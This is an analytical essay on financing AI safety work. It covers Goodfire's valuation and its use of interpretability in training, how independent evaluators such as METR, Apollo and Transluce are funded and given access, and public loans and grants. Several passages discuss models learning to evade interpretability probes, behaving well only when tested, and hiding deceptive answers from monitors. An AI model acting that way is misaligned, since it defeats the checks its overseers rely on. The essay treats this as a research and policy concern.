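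Goodfire's first main product, Ember, gave customers this kind of access to the internals of models from different developers, according to Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised on the Series A. By 2026 Goodfire offered what it calls a "model design environment", which customers use to study a model and its training data, change how the model behaves, and monitor it in use.

Besides customers who want to control a model, Goodfire has some who want to learn from one. Prima Mente, for example, had trained a model on the chemical marks that help control how genes work. Goodfire examined the model and identified a new class of biomarkers that could help detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Microsoft, and announced a partnership in materials science in 2025.

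*Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Balsam and McGrath, describes a first wave of blue-chip customers. But Goodfire's Series B announcement gives no revenue figure, and a well-known partner may pay little or nothing. The company says it works with its partners "deeply and selectively", which sounds more like consulting than ordinary software sales. If each new customer takes up a lot of researchers' time, sales will be harder to expand.

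### What the valuation demands

The Series B investors need $450 million back to triple their $150 million. They hold a 12% stake, so they need an exit at $3.75 billion. If Goodfire raises another round and the new investors take 30% of the company, the Series B stake falls to 8.4% and the required exit rises to about $5.4 billion.

Even $3.75 billion is more than five times what F5 agreed to pay for the AI security company Zenity. F5's price was about 17 to 26 times Zenity's expected annual sales. At that ratio, Goodfire would need yearly sales of roughly $145 million to $220 million to be worth $3.75 billion. If a typical customer paid $2 million a year, it would need 72 to 110 customers.

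Nanosolar, a thin-film solar company, shows what can happen when a company raises large sums too early. It raised about twice as much as Goodfire, and after its valuation collapsed, investors who had bought at the peak valuation would have had shares worth about 2 cents for each dollar they had paid.

However, the two companies faced different uncertainties. People were already buying solar panels, and Nanosolar had to find out whether it could make a reliable one cheaply enough. Goodfire's tools already work on some problems, but nobody knows how many customers will pay for them. Goodfire can find out one customer at a time without building a factory, so its investors could learn the answer for much less money than Nanosolar's did.

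Goodfire's investors have only partly used that advantage. They began with a small round, as staged investing requires, but the company's valuation then rose more than sixfold in ten months without any published sales figures to support it. The investors may have seen private figures, or the valuation may have reflected the founders' reputation and the general excitement about AI.

Just as Nanosolar had to compete with cheap silicon panels, Goodfire could have to compete with free tools and the large developers' own interpretability teams. It added to the free tools in January 2025 by releasing sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. But if Goodfire fails, another AI company may still want to hire its researchers, which would probably recover more of the investors' money than auctioning solar equipment did.

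### Using interpretability to train models

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath proposes controlling what a model learns during training, which he calls intentional design.

His example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. To see both effects, Goodfire looks at the gradient, which shows how the model's internal numbers would have to change for it to predict the text better. It then scores each feature:

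score of a feature = average over the text of (how active the feature is × how closely the gradient lines up with it)

The features with large scores are the ones that training on the text would change most, so researchers can read their labels to see what the model is about to learn. They could then let it learn the maths without the pirate habit. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model learns the same habit another way. McGrath says other methods can select what the model learns, though so far mostly for fairly simple behaviour.

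Goodfire has already used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up. It used a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is made up. During training, Goodfire rewarded the model when the probe detected fewer hallucinations.

A model can learn to evade the probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which read the text but did not change during training. The model being trained could not improve its score just by changing its own internals, although it could still learn to phrase false statements in ways the probe would not detect. In Goodfire's tests, the method kept working through training on billions of tokens (pieces of text), and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

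### The fear of losing an independent check

Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability as a final check on a model. A model might behave well in tests only because it detects that it is being tested, and its internals might reveal this. The check is much less useful if the developer has already trained the model to pass it.

Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in a test, and a probe catches 90 of them. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe catches only five. That result could mean that the model is now almost completely honest, or that it still gives 100 deceptive answers, 95 of them in a form the probe misses.

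Critics call training of this kind "the most forbidden technique". The post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* asks whether choosing among parts of the gradient avoids the problem. One commenter replied that it would do so only if researchers understood every part, because otherwise the unwanted behaviour would move into the parts they don't understand.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, a post by an interpretability researcher, defends research on using model internals in training. It argues that developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that no one has shown that using internals is always worse. It adds that interpretability is not yet a reliable way to inspect models, so there is less to lose than critics suggest. The researcher is more worried about some versions, such as repeatedly retraining the probe during training,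 which could produce a model that no probe can read.

A commenter replied that developers will adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved that it hides bad behaviour. This is a serious objection to selling the technique but a weaker one to researching it, because finding that proof would require studying the technique.

McGrath accepts that the concern is real. He suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer can run a slow, thorough inspection once before release. He adds that all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

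McGrath's answer depends on the two sets of tools having different weaknesses. If each set misses 10% of deceptive answers for unrelated reasons, only 1% will escape both. If they fail for the same reason, up to 10% will escape both, and training may push the model towards those answers. He acknowledges that today's most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how models store information. Goodfire's hallucination result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on a model that had learned to hide its aims.

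### Whether the large AI developers will pay

McGrath called the companies training the most advanced models "terrible customers", although they seem the obvious customers for intentional design. He made the comment in a forum discussion after *themanxloiner's shortform* asked in February 2026 whether Goodfire's new funding round was a big deal.

There are very few developers to sell to, and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile for Goodfire. At that price, a developer would have good reason to build the technology itself, since it already employs people with the right skills. Goodfire would also find it hard to fit its methods into a developer's training system without revealing how they work.

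A critic in the discussion could not see how else the investors expected to make their money. In a similar exchange after the post defending the research, its author thought that Goodfire might earn a lot from reliable scientific discoveries or from businesses that train their own models, but that investors might also just be making a very speculative bet.

The critic expected a large developer to buy Goodfire eventually, which would avoid most of the problems McGrath had listed. Nine months later, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the startup. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches that summer. The talks covered a possible partnership as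 well as a purchase, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. OpenAI also chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors that November.

At $5 billion, the Series B investors would have received $600 million, or four times their money, in less than a year. The later round would have diluted the Series A investors' stake from 25% to 22%, which would have been worth $1.1 billion, or 22 times their money. Those would be excellent returns, but a price that a buyer considered is much weaker evidence than a completed sale.

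The OpenAI talks suggest that Goodfire's investors could earn large returns even if the company never sells much to ordinary customers. A developer might pay billions for a team that could explain a dangerous failure in its models. But only a few buyers could pay that much, so the value of the investment could depend on the plans of one or two of them.

McGrath's promises also would not automatically bind a new owner if Goodfire were sold. He said in the discussion that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, and that he would support using these training methods on a leading model only once the testing problem had a strong solution. He declined to rule out selling to the leading developers, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools.

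### The case for for-profit safety companies

Supporters of safety start-ups argue first that companies have more places to seek money. Most grants for AI safety come from a small number of funders, while a company that one venture firm turns down can try dozens of others. A company can also offer its staff shares, which a non-profit cannot.

Having many investors protects a company less than it seems to, because they can all lose interest at once, much as cleantech investors did after the 2008 financial crisis. A safety company that needs several more funding rounds would face the same problem if investors turned against AI.

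Supporters also value revenue as a test of usefulness. A research group can live on grants for years while producing work that nobody uses, but a company that cannot sell its product will eventually close, and others can learn from its failure.

That test works best when the buyer receives most of the benefit. A company that chose its products by revenue would drop a safety evaluation that mainly protected the public, even if the total benefit far exceeded the cost. Low sales can mean either that a safety product is useless or that the people it protects aren't the ones paying for it.

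The strongest argument for companies may be that they can distribute safety products widely. When someone pays by card, the shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank can each check for fraud. AI systems also pass information through several companies' software, and a safety product could work at any of those points. Once businesses can buy such a product, a government can more easily require them to use it. Goodfire chooses its partners selectively and is still far from such wide distribution.

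### The case against

Critics worry that safety companies will drift towards whatever sells. Supporters reply that some drift is healthy, because the original idea may have been wrong. A company may drop a project because it didn't work or because nobody would pay for it, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which.

Goodfire's July 2025 essay *On optimism for interpretability* already included editing models and intentional design among the uses of interpretability seven months before the Series B, so the company's interest in training is not clear evidence of drift. McGrath also agreed with a commenter who said that training was only one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits. The critic in that discussion doubted this, citing Goodfire's marketing and people who had worked with the company.

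Secrecy is another concern, since a company has a commercial reason to hide its best methods. Supporters answer that hidden research is better than none, and that companies sometimes give important inventions away, as Volvo did with its three-point seat belt. But the argument that hidden research is better than none assumes that companies bring new people into the field. Goodfire's staff include people who left DeepMind, non-profits and academic careers, and some of them might have published similar work if Goodfire didn't exist. Goodfire does publish much of its research, so secrecy may keep little from the field.

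The critic also accused Goodfire of asking employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, some of which were secret. McGrath said the company's standard paperwork no longer included such agreements, but would not discuss the details. These agreements matter more at a safety company than at most start-ups, because employees may be the first to notice that a method is hiding bad behaviour.

Some critics go further and argue that safety products help developers build more powerful AI. Models that make things up and misbehave are harder to sell, so fixing those faults could speed up the race between developers. Supporters reply that developers are racing for money and national advantage anyway. The critics' argument also applies to successful safety research by a non-profit, so it can't be a reason to prefer a non-profit to a company.

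Companies have an extra incentive to make models more capable, because customers will pay for it. McGrath expects intentional design to let models learn from fewer examples and from written feedback. Both would make training cheaper or better, even if the resulting model were no safer.

Investors who care about safety and have enough influence could reduce these pressures by accepting slower growth or supporting a founder who turns down a harmful deal. Juniper Ventures was one of at least nine investors in Goodfire's Series B, and most of the others were general venture firms or corporate investors. Specialist funding can also disappear, as most of it has in climate technology since 2021.

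### Anthropic as evidence for both sides

Supporters and critics both cite Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and it listed its shares in November 2026. Its annualised revenue had reportedly passed $65 billion by August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026).

Supporters argue that Anthropic shows a company with safety-minded founders can gain influence that no research group has. Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its investment in Goodfire also supports the claim that one successful company can help fund the next.

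Critics regard Anthropic as the clearest example of drift, because it began as a safety company and now builds some of the most powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have arrived more slowly without the two companies' rivalry. Anthropic's contribution to that speed is hard to know, since OpenAI had other competitors.

Anthropic is a poor guide to whether customers will pay for safety itself, because its customers pay mainly for capable models, and that income supports its safety research. Goodfire has no comparable product, so it must persuade customers to pay for interpretability directly or sell itself to a company that can fund the research from other income.

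## Independent evaluators of frontier AI models: who pays them

An independent evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. It has far fewer potential customers than Goodfire, which can look for them among hospitals, research institutes and software companies. Perhaps five to ten companies train frontier models, the most capable ones. Most of the benefit of an evaluator's work also goes to the public, who don't pay for it.

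METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all do this work, but they pay for it in different ways.

### Donations, fees and gifts from developers' staff

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people who work at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a donor initiative that also backed the think tank RAND's work on AI misuse, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

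METR takes no money from AI companies and does its risk assessments without compensation, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept a lot of free tokens for running the companies' models.

METR has also become stricter about donors. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by a frontier company's employee or at an employee's direction, according to METR's *Why donate?*

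Apollo Research began with philanthropic money, including a grant listed as Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, but has moved towards earning its income. It studies scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals, as its chief executive explains in Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation like Goodfire. It cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI agents.

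Apollo generally charges the organisations it evaluates a fair market price, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It turns down work if the pay depends on the result, and it won't take other grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in that organisation stay out of the evaluation.

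Transluce, a nonprofit, has not yet charged developers for evaluations, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to do so if it discloses the payments. In 2025, it received 32% of its revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and another 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, but Transluce would lose more than a third of its revenue if they all stopped giving.

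| Evaluator | Legal form | Main source of money | Payment from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations, excluding those from frontier developers' staff | None, but accepts free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, announced January 2026 | Philanthropy at first, now also fees | Generally asks for a market price |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Donations, 38% from Anthropic and OpenAI staff in 2025 | Allowed, but none for evaluations by November 2026 |

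### The access agreements of autumn 2026

An evaluator needs a developer's permission as well as money. Outsiders can test a released model, but only the developer can show them how it trained the model or what the model did inside the company.

Until recently, that permission came with tight control over publication. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement at the top of the report.

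In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms, under which a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on narrower terms, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

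Between August and October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

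A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic to explain. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter dated 4 December that the missing information could help other developers move faster. White declined to give the committee the full report, but accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which makes its independence more important.

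OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disclosing conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask to delay publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

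Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each participating staff member and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing and equipment but does not pay Transluce for the work.

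Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about the internal model. This is a serious restriction, because a developer's newest and most capable models are often unreleased. However, the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Several safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

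### When the developer chooses the evaluator

A paid evaluator may go easy on a customer to keep its business, and the pressure to do so is unusually strong with so few customers. An evaluator with five equal clients loses 20% of its revenue if one leaves over a harsh report, compared with 0.5% for an accounting firm with 200 equal clients. The other four developers will also have noticed which evaluator wrote the report.

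Letting a developer choose its evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators would put the chance of a serious failure at 2%, 5% and 10%, because they make different reasonable assumptions. A developer that knows their methods can hire the first, and the public then sees only the lowest estimate. Apollo's rule that pay can't depend on the outcome doesn't prevent this, because the developer chooses before the work begins.

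Even without taking payment, METR depends on developers for access, and each developer decides whether to keep giving it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this influenced the design of the exercise. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without public notice.

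Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

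METR's published work is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. In May 2026, a METR review found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access a few months later. One adverse review shows that METR will criticise a company it depends on, but not what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product launch.

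Goodfire has a different conflict. It is assessing a developer that recently considered buying it, and one of its shareholders is Anthropic, a rival of that developer. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. Such a rule would not cover Goodfire's case, in which a developer holds equity in the evaluator.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

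One remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund, which a regulator uses to hire evaluators and assign them to companies. If eight developers each paid $5 million a year, the regulator would have $40 million a year to spend. A developer would still pay for its own assessment, but it could not pick a lenient evaluator or dismiss a harsh one.

Good evidence for this comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool and recheck a sample of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

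However, the rechecks may have mattered as much as the pool. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is scheming. An AI regulator would have to rely more on evaluators' judgement, and would need enough expertise of its own to tell good work from bad. It could also come under pressure from developers or from a government that wants its country's companies to win.

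Assignment requires a regulator with legal power, but governments can fund evaluators without one, as the AI Security Institute and the European AI Office already do on a small scale, and so can donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that donations make an evaluator independent. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an environmental evaluator funded by a charity with similar links to BP and Shell.

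Some of those links are easy to find. For example, Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which donates to METR, and he also invested in Goodfire. But an indirect link creates a weaker incentive than a contract. An investor with shares in several AI companies gains little from a lenient report on one of them, and might lose heavily from an accident. Bak-Coleman's stronger argument is that independence also depends on whether outsiders believe in it, especially when Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking the evidence.

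Evaluators have tried to set common rules through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of a dozen organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published a standard for outside evaluations in December 2025 that includes a conflict-of-interest policy, and in September 2026 it issued an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, on conditions for evaluators working inside developers. These rules make conflicts more visible, but the developer still chooses the evaluator.

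### Whether law creates customers

Developers already want outside evaluators for commercial and political reasons. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes assessments as a way to protect against blind spots and build trust. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But METR and Transluce are doing the resulting work for free, so an investor can't infer much about what developers would pay.

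A legal duty could change that by requiring more work than donors will fund. The existing rules are weaker than this.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but they can do the tests themselves. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they search and cannot find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The European AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would make the EU the customer.

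California came close to creating a market for outside audits. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

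In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Such a law might create less business for private evaluators than it appears to, because the government could do most of the testing itself.

Anthropic had been circulating another bill privately before Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. That would have made it easy for new firms to enter the market, including any that hoped to win customers by being lenient. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause that overrode some state laws. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027.

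Some proposals would create more work for evaluators than others. White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. To enforce it, somebody would have to measure that speed at every company covered, which is close to what METR did at Anthropic.

### How large the market could be

The agreements show roughly how much staff time an assessment needs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work on Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, which is about half a person-year. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI took six people four months, or two person-years.

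The estimate below assumes teams of six people. The low case assumes that the law requires each developer to host one team for eight months a year. In the middle case each developer hosts two teams all year, and in the high case it hosts five. The prices are guesses that cover pay, computing, overheads and profit. They are high because evaluators compete with AI companies for staff.

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
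|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Full-time evaluators at each | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Yearly price per evaluator | $600,000 | $800,000 | $1 million |
| Total market per year | $12 million | $77 million | $300 million |

The low figure is not absurd. In late 2025, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work, including assessing risk across the whole frontier industry, could use about $5 million in 2026.

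Developers could easily afford even the high figure, which comes to $30 million each, or about 0.05% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. They lack a reason to pay, but a law could create one.

But a market can be affordable for its customers and still be too small for venture investors. Suppose one company wins half the market and is then bought for twice its annual sales, a plausible price for a business that mainly sells its employees' time. In the middle case, the company would be worth $77 million. The 12% stake used elsewhere in this comparison would be worth $9.2 million, only 1.3 times an average Series A investment of $7 million. In the high case, the stake would be worth $36 million, about five times the investment.

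A fivefold return is good for one small investment, but the exit that produces it is far below the $1.25 billion that a $100 million fund is likely to need from its best company. At a price of twice annual sales, an evaluator would need $625 million of revenue to sell for that much, which is more than double the entire market in the high case.

At the higher price-to-sales ratio that F5 agreed to pay for the AI security company Zenity, an evaluator would need only about $48 million to $74 million in yearly sales. But an evaluator is unlikely to get that ratio because it has to send people to each developer, so adding a customer costs it more than it costs a software company. Automated testing might reduce that cost difference, but it would also give customers a reason to expect lower prices.

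Apollo's product team gives it a larger potential market, because any business that uses AI agents might buy monitoring software, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If Apollo seeks investors, they would be investing mostly in a product similar to AI security software. The evaluation work could earn relatively little but bring Apollo expertise and a good reputation.

Competitors could further reduce the market for any one firm. METR's free work may undercut companies that charge, unless a law requires more assessments than METR can carry out. Accenture's arrival suggests that large consulting firms might take much of the remaining market, as large accounting firms do in financial audits. These consulting firms can pay for new staff out of existing profits, so they do not need venture capital.

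### If the law never comes

An investor who backs an evaluator in the hope that assessments will become compulsory risks the law never passing. Clean energy investors took a similar risk, and the 2010 election ended hopes for a national limit on carbon emissions. The 2024 veto of California's SB 1047 shows how quickly the same could happen in AI. A fund that had invested that summer, expecting yearly audits to begin in 2026, would have had to wait for another law with less of its ten-year term remaining.

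The parallel with cleantech has an important limit, because evaluation costs much less. Donors can pay a few dozen researchers indefinitely without needing an exit, but they could never have paid for all the solar factories and biofuel plants that cleantech companies wanted to build. In October 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That grant is nearly twice the yearly market in the low case.

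Relying on donors has risks too. Many donors know each other and follow the same advice, so they could change their minds at the same time. Some also have wealth that depends on the AI industry. Transluce's donors at Anthropic may be much richer since the company listed its shares, but a fall in AI share prices would leave them with less to give, possibly just when developers were cutting their own safety spending.

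One advantage a nonprofit evaluator has over a venture-backed company is that it has no shareholders who need to sell, so OpenAI could not buy METR from its investors as it bought Promptfoo. A developer could still hire away METR's staff. Barnes has written that METR's fundraising partly limits its recruiting, given how much AI companies now pay.

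## Public loans, grants and purchases for AI safety companies

Much of the benefit of AI safety work goes to the public, so governments have a reason to pay for it, and they can spend far more than donors. They can give a company money, buy shares in it, buy its product or lend to it. By December 2026 the UK was doing the first three for AI companies, though few of the sums it had announced were for companies that specialise in safety. No government appears to have lent to a company whose main business is making AI safe or secure.

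### Where British public money goes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, leads an international fund for research into making AI behave as intended. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Some of this money came from AI developers, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Private funders also offer venture capital for commercial projects. The government had planned a second round for summer 2026, but applications have closed and the institute thinks a similar programme is unlikely that year.

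The institute also runs a Challenge Fund, which pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project but accepts only universities and nonprofits, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This rules out Goodfire, though METR could in principle apply.

The UK science department focused on assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should. It counted 524 companies in the British assurance market and valued their output at about £1 billion in 2024, though independent firms made up a fairly small part of that. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Four months later, the government gave the National Physical Laboratory £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement, which *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls a central pillar of the same fund. If that money comes out of the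 £11 million, about £500,000 is left for everyone else. In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the full £11 million as support for research, pilots and prototypes.

Much larger sums are available to AI companies in general. Sovereign AI, a £500 million state venture fund, invests up to £10 million in a start-up alongside private investors on market terms, according to the fund's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026). Trust, safety and assurance is one of the fund's five priority sectors, according to its *Backing British AI Startups*.

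Sovereign AI also runs a £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer of British AI companies. It announced the first two contracts on 2 December 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Neither contract went to an AI safety company. Arondite will get £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models, and Doubleword will get £2 million to make models cheaper to run.

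In October 2026 the government announced another £60 million for the state venture fund and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's money is for its own testing and research. AI security companies may have a better chance of winning part of the £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security that the government announced at the same time.

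### The nearest existing loans

The best-known public loans to young technology companies come from the US Department of Energy. These loans are for energy projects and vehicles, according to GAO. An AI safety company would therefore not qualify.

The US Defense Department's Office of Strategic Capital comes closer. It had up to $984 million for loans of $10 million to $150 million, and its 31 eligible technology categories include cybersecurity, according to DefenseScoop. But the loans pay for property, plant and equipment, plus some related costs. *OSC Credit Program FAQs* (2024) describes the office's first product as equipment finance for manufacturers that want to expand or modernise their factories. A company making tamper-resistant AI chips might therefore qualify, but one that needed $10 million for researchers' salaries would not.

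European lenders have been more willing to finance software. In June 2025 the European Investment Bank, which EU governments own, lent €25 million to Gatewatcher, a French company that uses AI to detect attacks on computer networks. FinTech Global's *Cybersecurity firm Gatewatcher lands €25m from EIB* (2025) describes the loan as venture debt, which is designed for young companies. The loan was the bank's largest of this type in cybersecurity, according to the European Investment Bank's *European bank backs French cyber company with €25m*. Gatewatcher does not protect AI itself, and it was a much safer borrower than a new research company because it was ten years old and had hundreds of customers.

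### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee some of the borrowing needed to build AI data centres. She said the guarantee "allows the financing to happen" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). After heavy criticism, Friar said she had meant only that government and industry should both play a part.

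David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). But OpenAI had asked the government to make data centres eligible for manufacturing incentives. Officials then told reporters that the administration was not considering a backstop (Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025)).

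Democrats attacked the idea too. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House in a letter whether it planned to support AI companies with taxpayers' money (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In January 2026 she wrote that loan guarantees were important tools but should not leave taxpayers with the risk while executives and investors got rich (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

Both parties therefore objected before anyone had proposed a specific loan. They were reacting to a very large company with wealthy shareholders, but a $10 million loan to a safety start-up would attract less attention. Indirect help also seems easier to defend. One example is the federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island reactor that will supply Microsoft with power.

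Still, a public fund for AI safety could face Warren's complaint. If the government pays an evaluator to test a rich developer's models, the developer avoids paying for the test.

### What a safety company would have to pay for a loan

A lender to a factory or power plant can seize the building and equipment after a default. A research company's main assets are its staff, who can leave, and its code, which may be worth little without them. Technology made up only about an eighth of the price SentinelOne paid for Prompt Security, and the code would probably sell for less in a bankruptcy.

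Suppose a government makes ten loans of $10 million each to AI safety companies. Four default, and the government recovers 10% of each of those loans. It loses 4 × $9 million = $36 million. The other six companies borrowed $60 million in total, so to cover the loss they must pay back an extra $36 million, or 60% of what they borrowed, on top of the government's own cost of borrowing. This ignores discounting. In general:

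extra charge = share that default × (1 − share recovered) ÷ share that repay

The table gives the extra charge over the whole life of the loan.

| Defaults out of ten | Lender recovers 10% | Lender recovers 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 60% | 27% |
| 8 | 360% | 160% |

On a five-year loan repaid at the end, a 60% charge is about 12 percentage points of simple interest a year, and a 360% charge is 72 points. Charges this high would push more borrowers into default, and a company that could afford them would do better to sell shares.

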